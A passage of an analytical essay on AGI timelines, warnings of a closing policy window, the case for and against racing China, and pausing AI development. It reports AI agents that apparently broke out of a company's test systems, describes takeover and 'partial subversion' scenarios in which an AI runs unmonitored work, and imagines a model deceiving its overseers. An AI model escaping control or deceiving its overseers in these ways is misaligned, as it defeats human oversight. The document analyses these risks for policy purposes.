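Other forecasters expect AGI later, though they define it differently. Median forecasts on the forecasting site Metaculus also moved later over part of this period, and in July 2026 the median for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts, reported a median of 2050 in June 2026. Its panel was forecasting AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel considered 80 percent likely, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40 percent.

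These are all forecasts of capability, and they change too much to support a deadline in a particular year. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved about two and a half years later in nine months, then about a year and a half earlier in three months. A commenter on the forum version of the April *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* corrected their own comparison of their dates with the group's and added that their views were not very stable on reflection. Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, but a government that had begun something irreversible because of the 2028 date would have had to explain, by January 2026, why it had not waited.

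Newspapers made the forecasts sound more dramatic. When Kokotajlo gave a later date for AI that can code autonomously, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said "AI doom" had been postponed. His group published its history of forecasts partly to correct such reports.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders invited Geoffrey Hinton to a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September, according to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026). NDTV Profit's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), which credits NBC News, reports that when asked how long lawmakers had to act, Hinton answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year."

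Hinton supported his one-year deadline for Congress by observing that many researchers now expect superintelligence in "only a few years", where they used to say thirty or fifty. The deadline does not follow without a further claim, for example that a law would take two years to have any effect. He may well believe something like that, but listeners need to know what it is to check the deadline. Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time* changed the year for lawmakers to act into a year for humans "to control AI".

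Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback, leads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series on AI safety, in Toronto from 9 to 11 November. The transcript, in 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), opens with his claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that even the American president could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military.

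Christiano acknowledged that he had little basis for an exact figure, since he had no quantitative model and knew of no similar past cases from which to calculate a rate. He thought a takeover would be about as likely as not if companies built AI in the fastest and easiest way. He did not expect them to do that, so he hoped the real probability was much lower, but he still called the risk exceptionally high.

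His nearer dates varied. On the first night he saw meaningful risk within six to 12 months, and on the second, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), within six to 18. In October he had given the six-to-18-month range for a different event. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* quotes him on a "real chance" that AI systems would by then be so capable that people could hardly defeat them if the systems tried to escape control. That forecast is about capability, and a takeover would also require the systems to try.

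Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), citing Gizmodo, reports that in September Christiano had estimated a 4 percent chance of a catastrophic loss of control within a year and 15 percent within three. Nobody can tell from the words "high risk" whether he had changed his mind by November. Fifteen percent is certainly high for the end of human self-government, but many people who hear "high risk" will imagine something more likely than not. Neither figure is the probability that the window for a treaty or a law will close, since the time to pass one might run out long before a takeover.

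### How a range became 9 October 2027

A campaign website, *The clock is running*, counts down to 9 October 2027, which its makers describe as the moment when AI passes the point of "recoverable human oversight". They took their figures from Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), a supplement to *AI 2027* that covers hacking and the theft of AI models.

Dean measures an AI's hacking ability by how long a top team of five people would need for tasks that the AI completes half the time. He projected that the leading American company's AI would reach 400 hours in August 2027 and 200,000 hours in December. A poll of ten people at a security workshop suggested that an AI would need roughly 3,000 hours, about a working year, to take control of its own servers. The site's makers assumed steady exponential growth between the two projections and calculated when it would pass 3,000:

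ln(3,000/400) / ln(200,000/400) = 2.01 / 6.21 ≈ 0.32.

The crossing therefore comes about 32 percent of the way through the four months. That is 9 October if the count starts on 31 August, or 9 September if it starts on 1 August. Dean gives only the months, so the choice of starting day can move the countdown by a month.

The clock makes what is supposed to happen on that day seem clearer than it is. Dean calls the event partial subversion and gives it a probability of success that rises from 30 percent in August to 80 percent in December. In a partial subversion, an AI runs work that nobody monitors, and people can regain control only by shutting the computers down entirely. Because they can still do that, this would be a very serious security failure but not necessarily a point of no return.

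The clock counts down to a single day, but the range its makers print below it spans nearly four years, from February 2027 to late 2030. They explain that the events of 2027 could go about five times faster or slower, and dividing or multiplying the time from 1 January to 9 October 2027 by five does give those dates. But in *AI 2027* the factor of five applies to the pace of progress after AI can already do most of a research engineer's job. The authors were unsure when that stage would begin, and a late start would move the whole range later. The site also calls 9 October "the median estimate", but the authors had used "median guess" for the pace, and their median dates for AGI were later than 2027.

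### Why such warnings are hard to score

If 9 October 2027 passes without any obvious change, the clock's date could still have been right. A point of no return can pass without anyone noticing, because people may discover that they have lost their influence only when they try to use it. Takeover, as Christiano defines it, would be easier to recognise, but by then it would be too late to act on that knowledge.

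A warning can also prevent what it predicts. Before 2000, many computer programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong when the date came. Some people concluded that the danger had been invented, and pointed out that countries such as Italy had spent far less and hardly suffered. This is good evidence that some of the spending was unnecessary, but it doesn't show that all of it was, because those countries depended less on computers and often used software that suppliers elsewhere had already repaired. Programmers could also test for the danger directly, by setting a test machine's clock forward to 2000 and watching an unrepaired program fail.

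Protecting the ozone layer was a clearer success. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. British scientists reported a seasonal hole over Antarctica in 1985, governments agreed two years later to cut production, and the layer is now slowly recovering. Scientists can say with some confidence that the treaty made the difference, because they measured the gases and the ozone and understood the chemistry connecting them. Even so, the hole had been growing for several years before anyone announced it. A NASA satellite had recorded the low readings, but the processing software had flagged them as probable errors.

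Suppose that governments slow AI down in 2027 and no takeover has happened by 2030. Christiano could fairly argue that the slowdown worked, and a sceptic could fairly argue that nothing would have happened anyway. Researchers can't test AI systems that don't exist yet. They can test whether today's models try to escape or deceive, which is useful evidence about the mechanism, but they have to assume that the results carry over to much more capable systems.

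Speakers can also change the date, or state it vaguely enough to change it later. "Maybe a year, but not much more" could mean September 2027 or the following spring. Even a forecast of AI capability can be hard to judge. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the author expects Anthropic's prediction to have been clearly falsified by mid-2027, but notes that judging it could take longer if companies do not release their strongest systems. The probability Anthropic gave the prediction is also unclear, although some of the company's statements suggest more than 50 percent.

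The AI Futures Project is easier to check than most forecasters because it published many predictions of intermediate events. It graded them in August 2026, and its misses included the prediction that China would merge its AI companies into a single project. These grades test the group's account of how AI is progressing, but not whether people will eventually lose control.

### Passed dates and expert speakers

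How much a year without catastrophe should count against a warning depends on the probability the speaker gave, though people often dismiss a warning because earlier dates have passed. Christiano gave a probability of 4 percent for the first year. A listener might think it equally likely that the true figure is 4 percent or 0.1 percent. A year without catastrophe is 96 percent likely if the first figure is right and 99.9 percent likely if the second is, so after such a year the listener should still give Christiano's figure a 49 percent chance of being right. If he had said 90 percent, the same year would reduce that chance from 50 percent to about 9 percent.

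A quiet first year would not mean that the danger was fading, either. Christiano's September figures imply 11 percentage points of risk for the second and third years together, or about 6 percent in each year for people who get through the first. Someone who warned every year that there was "one year left" would deserve to lose their audience, but the danger does not depend on their credibility.

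Forecasters have also erred in the other direction. Lifland had a median of 2060 in 2021, partly because he thought people who work on AI safety were biased towards early dates. A year later he wrote that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated" progress on two well-known tests, and moved his median to about 2050. In 2025 forecasters made the opposite mistake, predicting more progress on benchmarks than happened. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* suggests that forecasters as a whole should not change their views much because of it. Someone can also expect rapid progress on benchmarks but late human-level AI, because they think benchmarks measure little of what matters.

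Accepting a date because an expert gave it is just as much of a mistake, since experts disagree. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, the AI Futures Project estimates that superintelligence is one to ten years away, while Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks today's systems are "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans. An expert may also not know about everything the date depends on. Hinton knows a great deal about neural networks, but he has no special knowledge of how fast Congress can legislate or how companies would respond, and how long Congress has depends partly on both.

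Experts sometimes see evidence that others cannot. Christiano said that three METR researchers had spent weeks at Anthropic going through private data and had reached a conclusion similar to his about the pace of progress, but could not publish the results. If his account is right, that is a reason to take him more seriously than an outsider who only reads the news, and a stronger reason to demand that the company publish the data. Gizmodo added that some safety organisations raise money and that urgency helps them do it, though it thought it cynical to leave the matter there. AI companies also have a financial interest in reassuring people, so motives are little help in judging who is right.

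### Signs that a window is closing

Signs of rising capability are the easiest to find. Christiano cited a test of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. AI systems completed fewer than 2 percent of these jobs acceptably a year ago and now complete around 40 percent. He also argued that AI had advanced mathematics more in October than in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if the same happened in AI research. He granted that AI research is "messier" than mathematics and depends more on computing power. These two signs would therefore be more worrying if AI were also visibly speeding up AI companies' own research.

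The AI Futures Project tries to measure this as coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so on his estimates the automated coder would arrive around May 2028, counting from August 2026. If today's uplift were only 1.04, which he treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, it would arrive in the spring of 2030. Much of the evidence comes from surveys of employees, and METR's study showed that programmers can misjudge even whether AI is speeding them up. Outsiders would therefore learn far more from independent measurements every few months than from another expert's predicted date.

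Other signs would show whether people are losing control of AI. Christiano expects that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on AI to check AI. Companies could report how much of this checking people still do themselves, and how often outside testers find cheating that the company's own monitors missed. Security failures are another sign. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out onto the internet and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kokotajlo's group thinks that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is yet secure against today's agents. If such incidents became harder to detect or took longer to stop, that would be much stronger evidence that the window is closing than a higher score in mathematics.

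The signs that the window for a remedy is closing depend on what makes that remedy work. The window for a treaty that relies on counting AI chips will close sooner if inspectors are losing track of the chips, or if developers need fewer of them to train a dangerous model. The window for a law that requires a shutdown switch will close sooner if companies fail their shutdown drills, or if hospitals and armies can no longer function while the systems are off. Some of these trends can reverse. If inspectors found a better way to locate chips, for example, the window for the treaty would stay open longer even as AI became more capable.

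## Does a short window justify racing, or does racing shorten the window?

One response to a closing window is racing, which means speeding up AI development to reach a decisive capability before a rival and then using it to shape what follows. Supporters argue that a country or company that holds back will not stop superintelligence from arriving, and will only let someone worse decide what happens when it does.

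### The case for getting there first

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the fullest case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers and to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. A country with superintelligence might even find and disable a rival's nuclear deterrent. A dictator could replace soldiers and police who might rebel with robots that would not, and might then rule permanently.

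Aschenbrenner expected China to join the race. He thought Chinese firms could make adequate chips, build power stations faster than American firms and steal the algorithms they lacked. He called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", because any government alarmed enough to sign one would also understand how much winning was worth, and could break the treaty in secret. He therefore wanted the United States to stay well ahead and use part of its lead for safety, for example by delaying six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion. Under his plan, the United States would offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win.

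Someone who cares only about keeping AI under control can accept this argument, because one careful leader with time to spare looks much safer than two governments racing so closely that neither dares to stop and test anything.

American officials have talked about AI as a race for two years. Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and that July the administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. In September 2026 Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that China would catch up and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*.

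But they have often meant something milder than Aschenbrenner does. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, talked about winning in terms of the world market share of American chips and models. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China. A government that expected a few months' lead to decide who dominated the world would be unlikely to sell its rival the means to catch up. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that a country can try to stay ahead in technology generally without racing to superintelligence.

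### How long would a lead have to be?

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's advantage over Iraq, and that a lead of months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is fast. By his figures, if a century of military progress takes ten years, a country needs a lead of two to three years to be 20 to 30 years ahead. For a two-month lead to do the same, progress would have to run at 120 to 180 times the usual speed, completing a century of research in seven to ten months.

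Even then, a new weapon is no use until someone has built it in quantity. Aschenbrenner answers that the first superintelligent systems might win by hacking alone, before there was time to build much. That is possible, but much narrower than a claim of general military superiority, and a rival could prepare for such an attack by keeping its most important weapons off computer networks.

So far, rivals have followed quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1 on several tests, and published the weights. According to a document that TechCrunch obtained, Anthropic told potential investors in 2023 that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. But at the end of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are still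 competing. A defender of racing can reply that leads will last only once AI does most AI research, and that a company which kept its best model to itself would be harder to copy. Both points are fair, but they make the case for racing depend on a sudden change that nobody has seen yet.

A narrow lead also makes it hard to be careful. Aschenbrenner himself says that a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety, while a two-year lead would leave some. A country two years ahead could delay for six months without losing, unlike one two months ahead, but it had little need to hurry in the first place. His argument therefore supports a long lead much more strongly than it supports fast development. In 2024 he put the most weight on stopping theft, because he expected American laboratories to leak key breakthroughs within one or two years. Better security lengthens the lead by slowing the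 follower rather than speeding up the leader, so it does not bring the threshold closer.

Anthropic gave up a little of its lead on 30 November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. The company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had pushed back the model's training, while *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delay to its release. The difference matters because a company that postpones a release but keeps training gives up sales without slowing down much. The announcement did not hurt Anthropic's share price, which rose about 7 percent that morning. But six weeks is only about a quarter of the delay that Aschenbrenner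 had in mind, and nobody knows how long the company would wait if a rival were about to overtake it.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic had partly answered that question in February, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary rules by which it manages catastrophic risks. The old policy set safeguards for each level of capability. Anthropic had committed to pause development if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The new version dropped that commitment. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

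Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the most careless would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore promised to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it holds a significant lead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses that lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case of this kind, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

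This policy doesn't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the situation Aschenbrenner considers most dangerous. If two companies have both adopted the policy but are level and lack adequate safeguards, neither has promised to wait, because neither has a lead or can see strong safeguards at the other. This is true even if both would gladly stop together.

The old pledge was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out that the 2023 version had an exception for an "extreme emergency", and that Anthropic later broadened it to cover any rival about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protections. The old policy also discouraged the company from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would be expensive. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer an honest statement to a promise that Anthropic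 would not have kept. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also blamed ambiguous tests of what models can do and a political climate that had come to favour competitiveness.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the promise, and that breaking it made later trust and coordination harder, both with Anthropic and between laboratories and governments. This is a serious problem for a company that cites a failure of coordination as its reason. Anthropic has since revised the policy three more times, most recently in May.

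### A model of teams that cut corners

Anthropic's worry that the most careless developer sets the pace is much older than the company. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave it a simple mathematical model in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

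Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), which equals *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But if the team would have won anyway, it has raised the chance of a disaster by ε, which gives an expected loss of ε/*n*. Teams cut corners until the gain and the loss are equal, which happens when

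*s* = μ / (*en*).

If μ is greater than *en*, the teams take full precautions. With two teams, μ = 1 and maximum enmity, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five such teams, it is 80 percent. If the enmity between the two teams falls by half, they take full precautions and the danger disappears. A larger μ also makes the race safer, because ability then matters more than the small advantage a team can get by taking risks.

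Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 2, according to their formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
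| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak also knows that it can win only by taking risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leader worries about the team just behind. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by lowering its own safety to *s* − Δ, so winning is worth *s* − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can therefore be as safe as

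*s* = Δ / *e*

before it becomes worth the runner-up's while to overtake, with a maximum of 1. Public information is not always the worst case. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 42 percent when everyone's capability is public and 56 percent when teams know only their own.

The formula for the leader partly supports Aschenbrenner, because a longer lead makes the winner more careful. At the greatest enmity, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of only 20 percent, while a lead of 1 allows full precautions. But safety also depends on enmity, which a government may increase by announcing a race. If enmity rises from 0.5 to 1, a team with a lead of 0.4 lowers its safety from 80 to 40 percent, and the chance of disaster rises from 20 to 60 percent. The team would have to double its lead to be as safe as before, which it will not do if its rival speeds up just as much.

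The result on information concerns what teams know about each other's capabilities. It is not an argument against inspections, because the model doesn't include agreements or checks on precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can get in the way of trust. The model optimistically assumes that a team can make its AI completely safe, which nobody knows how to do for superintelligence. But it has only one round, so no team can learn from another's near-disaster and slow down, which is pessimistic. The model shows how teams that all want to avoid a disaster can still choose to risk one, but these simplifications mean that its percentages are not forecasts.

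### Would a state rather not race?

Katzke and Futerman accept, as most defenders of racing do, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. They argue that if both claims are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

If China's leaders expected an American project to make their nuclear deterrent useless, they might attack the data centres before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only a few ways to avoid this risk. China might not understand the stakes, but then it would not be racing. America might keep the project secret, but a project that size would be hard to hide because it needs so much power and so many chips. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be close and neither side would have time for safety. Spying presents a similar problem, since a rival can keep up by stealing the results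 and has more reason to attack if it can't. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

The speed that would make a lead decisive would also make AI harder to control. If AI improved gradually, rivals could keep pace or intervene, so a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap. Such a leap leaves the least time to develop methods of control. Even if the system obeyed its owners, those owners would be a company, a project leader or a few officials, and a system that could defeat China's army could also help them seize power at home.

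For these reasons, Katzke and Futerman think both governments would rather hold back together than race. In their illustration, each gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each should therefore race if it expects the other to race, and hold back if it expects the other to hold back. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. It differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

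On these figures, a government needs very little trust in its rival to justify holding back. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability *r*, it expects 10*r* from holding back and 2*r* + (1 − *r*) from racing, so holding back is better if *r* is more than one in nine. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

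But a defender of racing can dispute the figures. If a government is confident it can control superintelligence and assigns a value of 12 instead of 2 to being the only one to have it, racing is better whatever the rival does, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A government bent on conquest might well reason this way.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a rational government races. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If the United States stops, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so racing is the smaller risk as long as nothing else changes. If racing also brought a separate 12 percent chance of an equally bad war, the total risk would be about 21 percent and stopping would be slightly better. An agreement that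 cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5 percent would make stopping much better. Fear of China is therefore not enough to decide whether to race, because the decision depends on how much America's behaviour changes China's.

The most important reply is that even governments that would prefer to stop together may race if neither can verify that the other has stopped. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary uses of AI, while Aschenbrenner thinks cheating would be too easy and too tempting. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) agrees that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI, but proposes new kinds of agreement rather than a race.

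Aschenbrenner proposes offering China a deal once America is clearly winning, which is when China would have the strongest reason to attack. He admits that the incentives to strike first would be "tremendous". America would promise China non-interference and a share of the benefits. But once America had superintelligence, nobody could make it keep the promise, and Chinese leaders would know this when they decided whether to accept.

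### How belief in a race creates one

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank whose depositors hear a false rumour that it is about to fail. They all withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a false belief leads people to act in ways that make it true. They then take the result as proof that they were right all along.

A mistaken belief that a race is under way can start one. Officials in one country wrongly believe that another is rushing towards superintelligence, so they spend more and make their research secret. The other government sees this, concludes that it is in a race and does the same. The first government's intelligence agencies then report, correctly, that the rival is racing. If a treaty would have taken three years to negotiate and the race brings the point of no return forward to two, the mistake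 has also left too little time for the treaty.

A false belief about the other side can cause a race only if at least one side would have held back had it trusted the other. Such a belief can therefore decide the outcome in a trust dilemma, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides race whatever they believe. To show that a race is inevitable, one would have to show that China would speed up even if it were sure that America would not, and not just that China is speeding up now.

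Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned that talk of an AI race, whether or not there was one, might make conflict more likely and encourage developers to cut corners on safety. *Against Aschenbrenner* similarly accuses *Situational Awareness* of making the dangerous world it describes more likely. Companies have spread the idea of a race, which Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces through newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. The article also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen citing the danger of Chinese dominance in an essay against AI safety regulation. The companies' financial interest helps explain why the idea spread so easily, but it doesn't show that the idea is false.

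The founding of OpenAI provides better evidence, because some of its founders' private messages have come out in court. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. OpenAI launched that December. Seven years later, the success of its chatbot ChatGPT pushed Google, whose lead the founders had feared, to move faster. Google's managers declared a "code red", and within months the company had released a rival chatbot and merged its two main AI laboratories.

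OpenAI's founding seems to have brought the race forward, though nobody can say by how much. Google had already bought the laboratory DeepMind in 2014, and Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Even without OpenAI, the profits would probably have attracted other competitors sooner or later.

The evidence about the motives of Anthropic's founders, who had worked at OpenAI, is less clear. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says they wanted to show that careful development was possible and to draw other companies into a "Race to the Top". He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field", and he rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Fear of a rival therefore explains Anthropic's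 decision to continue better than its decision to start. Mowshowitz argues that by racing to superintelligence in order to lead on safety, Anthropic induces others to race both on safety and to superintelligence.

Anthropic's early history also offers some support for racing. The company trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and at first kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and the race began anyway, so Anthropic's restraint had delayed it by a few months at most.

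### What is known of China's aims

In 2017 China's government set itself the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Both plans are ambitious, but neither is a crash programme to build superintelligence. Some Chinese companies do aim to build AGI or superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has named AGI as his goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke of going beyond AGI to superintelligence.

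Published plans could hide a secret programme, although a very large one would be hard to conceal. In 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party took AGI seriously. He was recommending a race against a rival that, by his own account, had not yet started racing.

TechRadar reports that when American AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, Beijing dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had written in the same appeal that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, so Chinese officials had some reason to see the proposal as a way of keeping China behind. But China also agreed that month to a hotline for reporting AI incidents. This supports the view that China will keep developing AI, but it does not show that China would rush to superintelligence whatever America did.

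If China is well behind, America has time to be more careful. Mowshowitz thinks America's lead is large enough for reasonable precautions, and says Amodei does too. China can't be both about to overtake America and too far behind to accept an equal agreement, though defenders of racing often describe it as both.

### The German bomb and the missile gap

Fear of a rival drove the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The fear was reasonable, since German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that fission might lead to extremely powerful bombs. By 1944 the project employed about 130,000 people, and by the end of the war it had cost about $2 billion.

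By the middle of 1942, the Germans had decided that an atomic bomb would take too long to build to affect the war. American investigators found strong evidence of this in a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg in November 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project the next month because it no longer had its original purpose, but almost everyone else stayed. They tested a bomb on 16 July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered, and in August the United States dropped two on Japan. Estimates of the deaths from those two bombs by the end of the year range from about 110,000 to 210,000.

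The project continued partly through momentum, but the United States was also still fighting Japan, and many of the scientists hoped the bomb would end the war and save lives. Rotblat remembered colleagues who simply wanted to find out whether it would work. But nobody in charge seems to have decided in advance what to do if the German bomb turned out not to exist, and by the time they knew, the project had acquired other purposes. Anyone who proposes to race China to superintelligence should say beforehand what evidence would persuade them to stop.

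The secrecy helped alert another rival, the Soviet Union. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. With the help of spies, the Soviets tested their own bomb in August 1949. A four-year lead in the most powerful weapon ever built did not give America lasting dominance. Defenders of racing can fairly reply that America had few bombs for most of that time and chose not to threaten war to keep its monopoly, and that a country with superintelligence might build up its power much faster.

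Fear of the missile gap rested on much weaker evidence. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, many Americans believed that the Soviets would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The table compares American estimates of the Soviet missile force in 1961 with its actual size.

| Date of estimate | Source | Soviet intercontinental missiles in 1961 |
|---|---|---|
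| August 1960 | US Air Force | 200 |
| August 1960 | CIA | 150 |
| August 1960 | US Army and Navy | 50 |
| September 1961 | Joint intelligence estimate | 10 to 25 |
| Later evidence | Actual deployment | about 4 |

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting about his missiles. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave the highest estimate. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. His defence secretary told reporters early in 1961 that there was no gap, but the administration still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union was now far behind. Historians usually count this among its reasons for putting missiles in Cuba in 1962, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. It might have built many of them anyway, but the false alarm had helped bring about the Soviet lead that Americans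 had feared.

Satellites corrected the missile estimates because launch sites are large and don't move. Satellites can also photograph data centres, but the photographs don't show whether the computers inside are serving customers or training a more powerful model, or how good that model is. It may therefore take much longer to discover a mistake about a rival's AI than about its missiles. The German bomb did not exist and there were hardly any Soviet missiles, but Chinese companies do build advanced AI, and anyone can test the models they release. Americans might still be wrong about whether China is trying to win a race to superintelligence.

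Unlike missiles, advanced AI might also design better versions of itself or escape its owners' control. The false alarm about missiles from 1957 to 1961 cost a great deal of money and made war more likely, but both governments still controlled their weapons when it ended. A false alarm about AI could lead a government to build a system it cannot control. Correcting the mistake would not end the competition either, because AI companies would still be competing for customers.

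## Does a short window justify pausing or slowing AI development?

A pause halts the training or release of more capable AI, either for a set time or until a condition is met. Pacing slows development so that safety work can keep up. Supporters of a pause and supporters of racing both expect AI to improve much faster once it does most AI research, but supporters of a pause think nobody, including the winner of a race, could control what followed.

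### Why the halt would have to come early

Suppose a company trains a new generation of models every six months and its staff need three months to examine each one properly, so they finish before the next one arrives. If AI researchers then cut the training time to one month and the staff still need three, the company will have trained three more generations by the time the staff finish examining the first. It can use AI to examine the models, but then people are relying on systems they have not checked. If the staff discover in the third month that the first model was deceiving them, that model may already have helped design the next three.

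A company that stops for a month also falls a whole generation behind at the new speed, compared with a sixth of a generation at the old one, so every company has more reason to wait for the others to stop first. Supporters of a pause conclude that governments must arrange it while people still do most of the research, or at least understand it.

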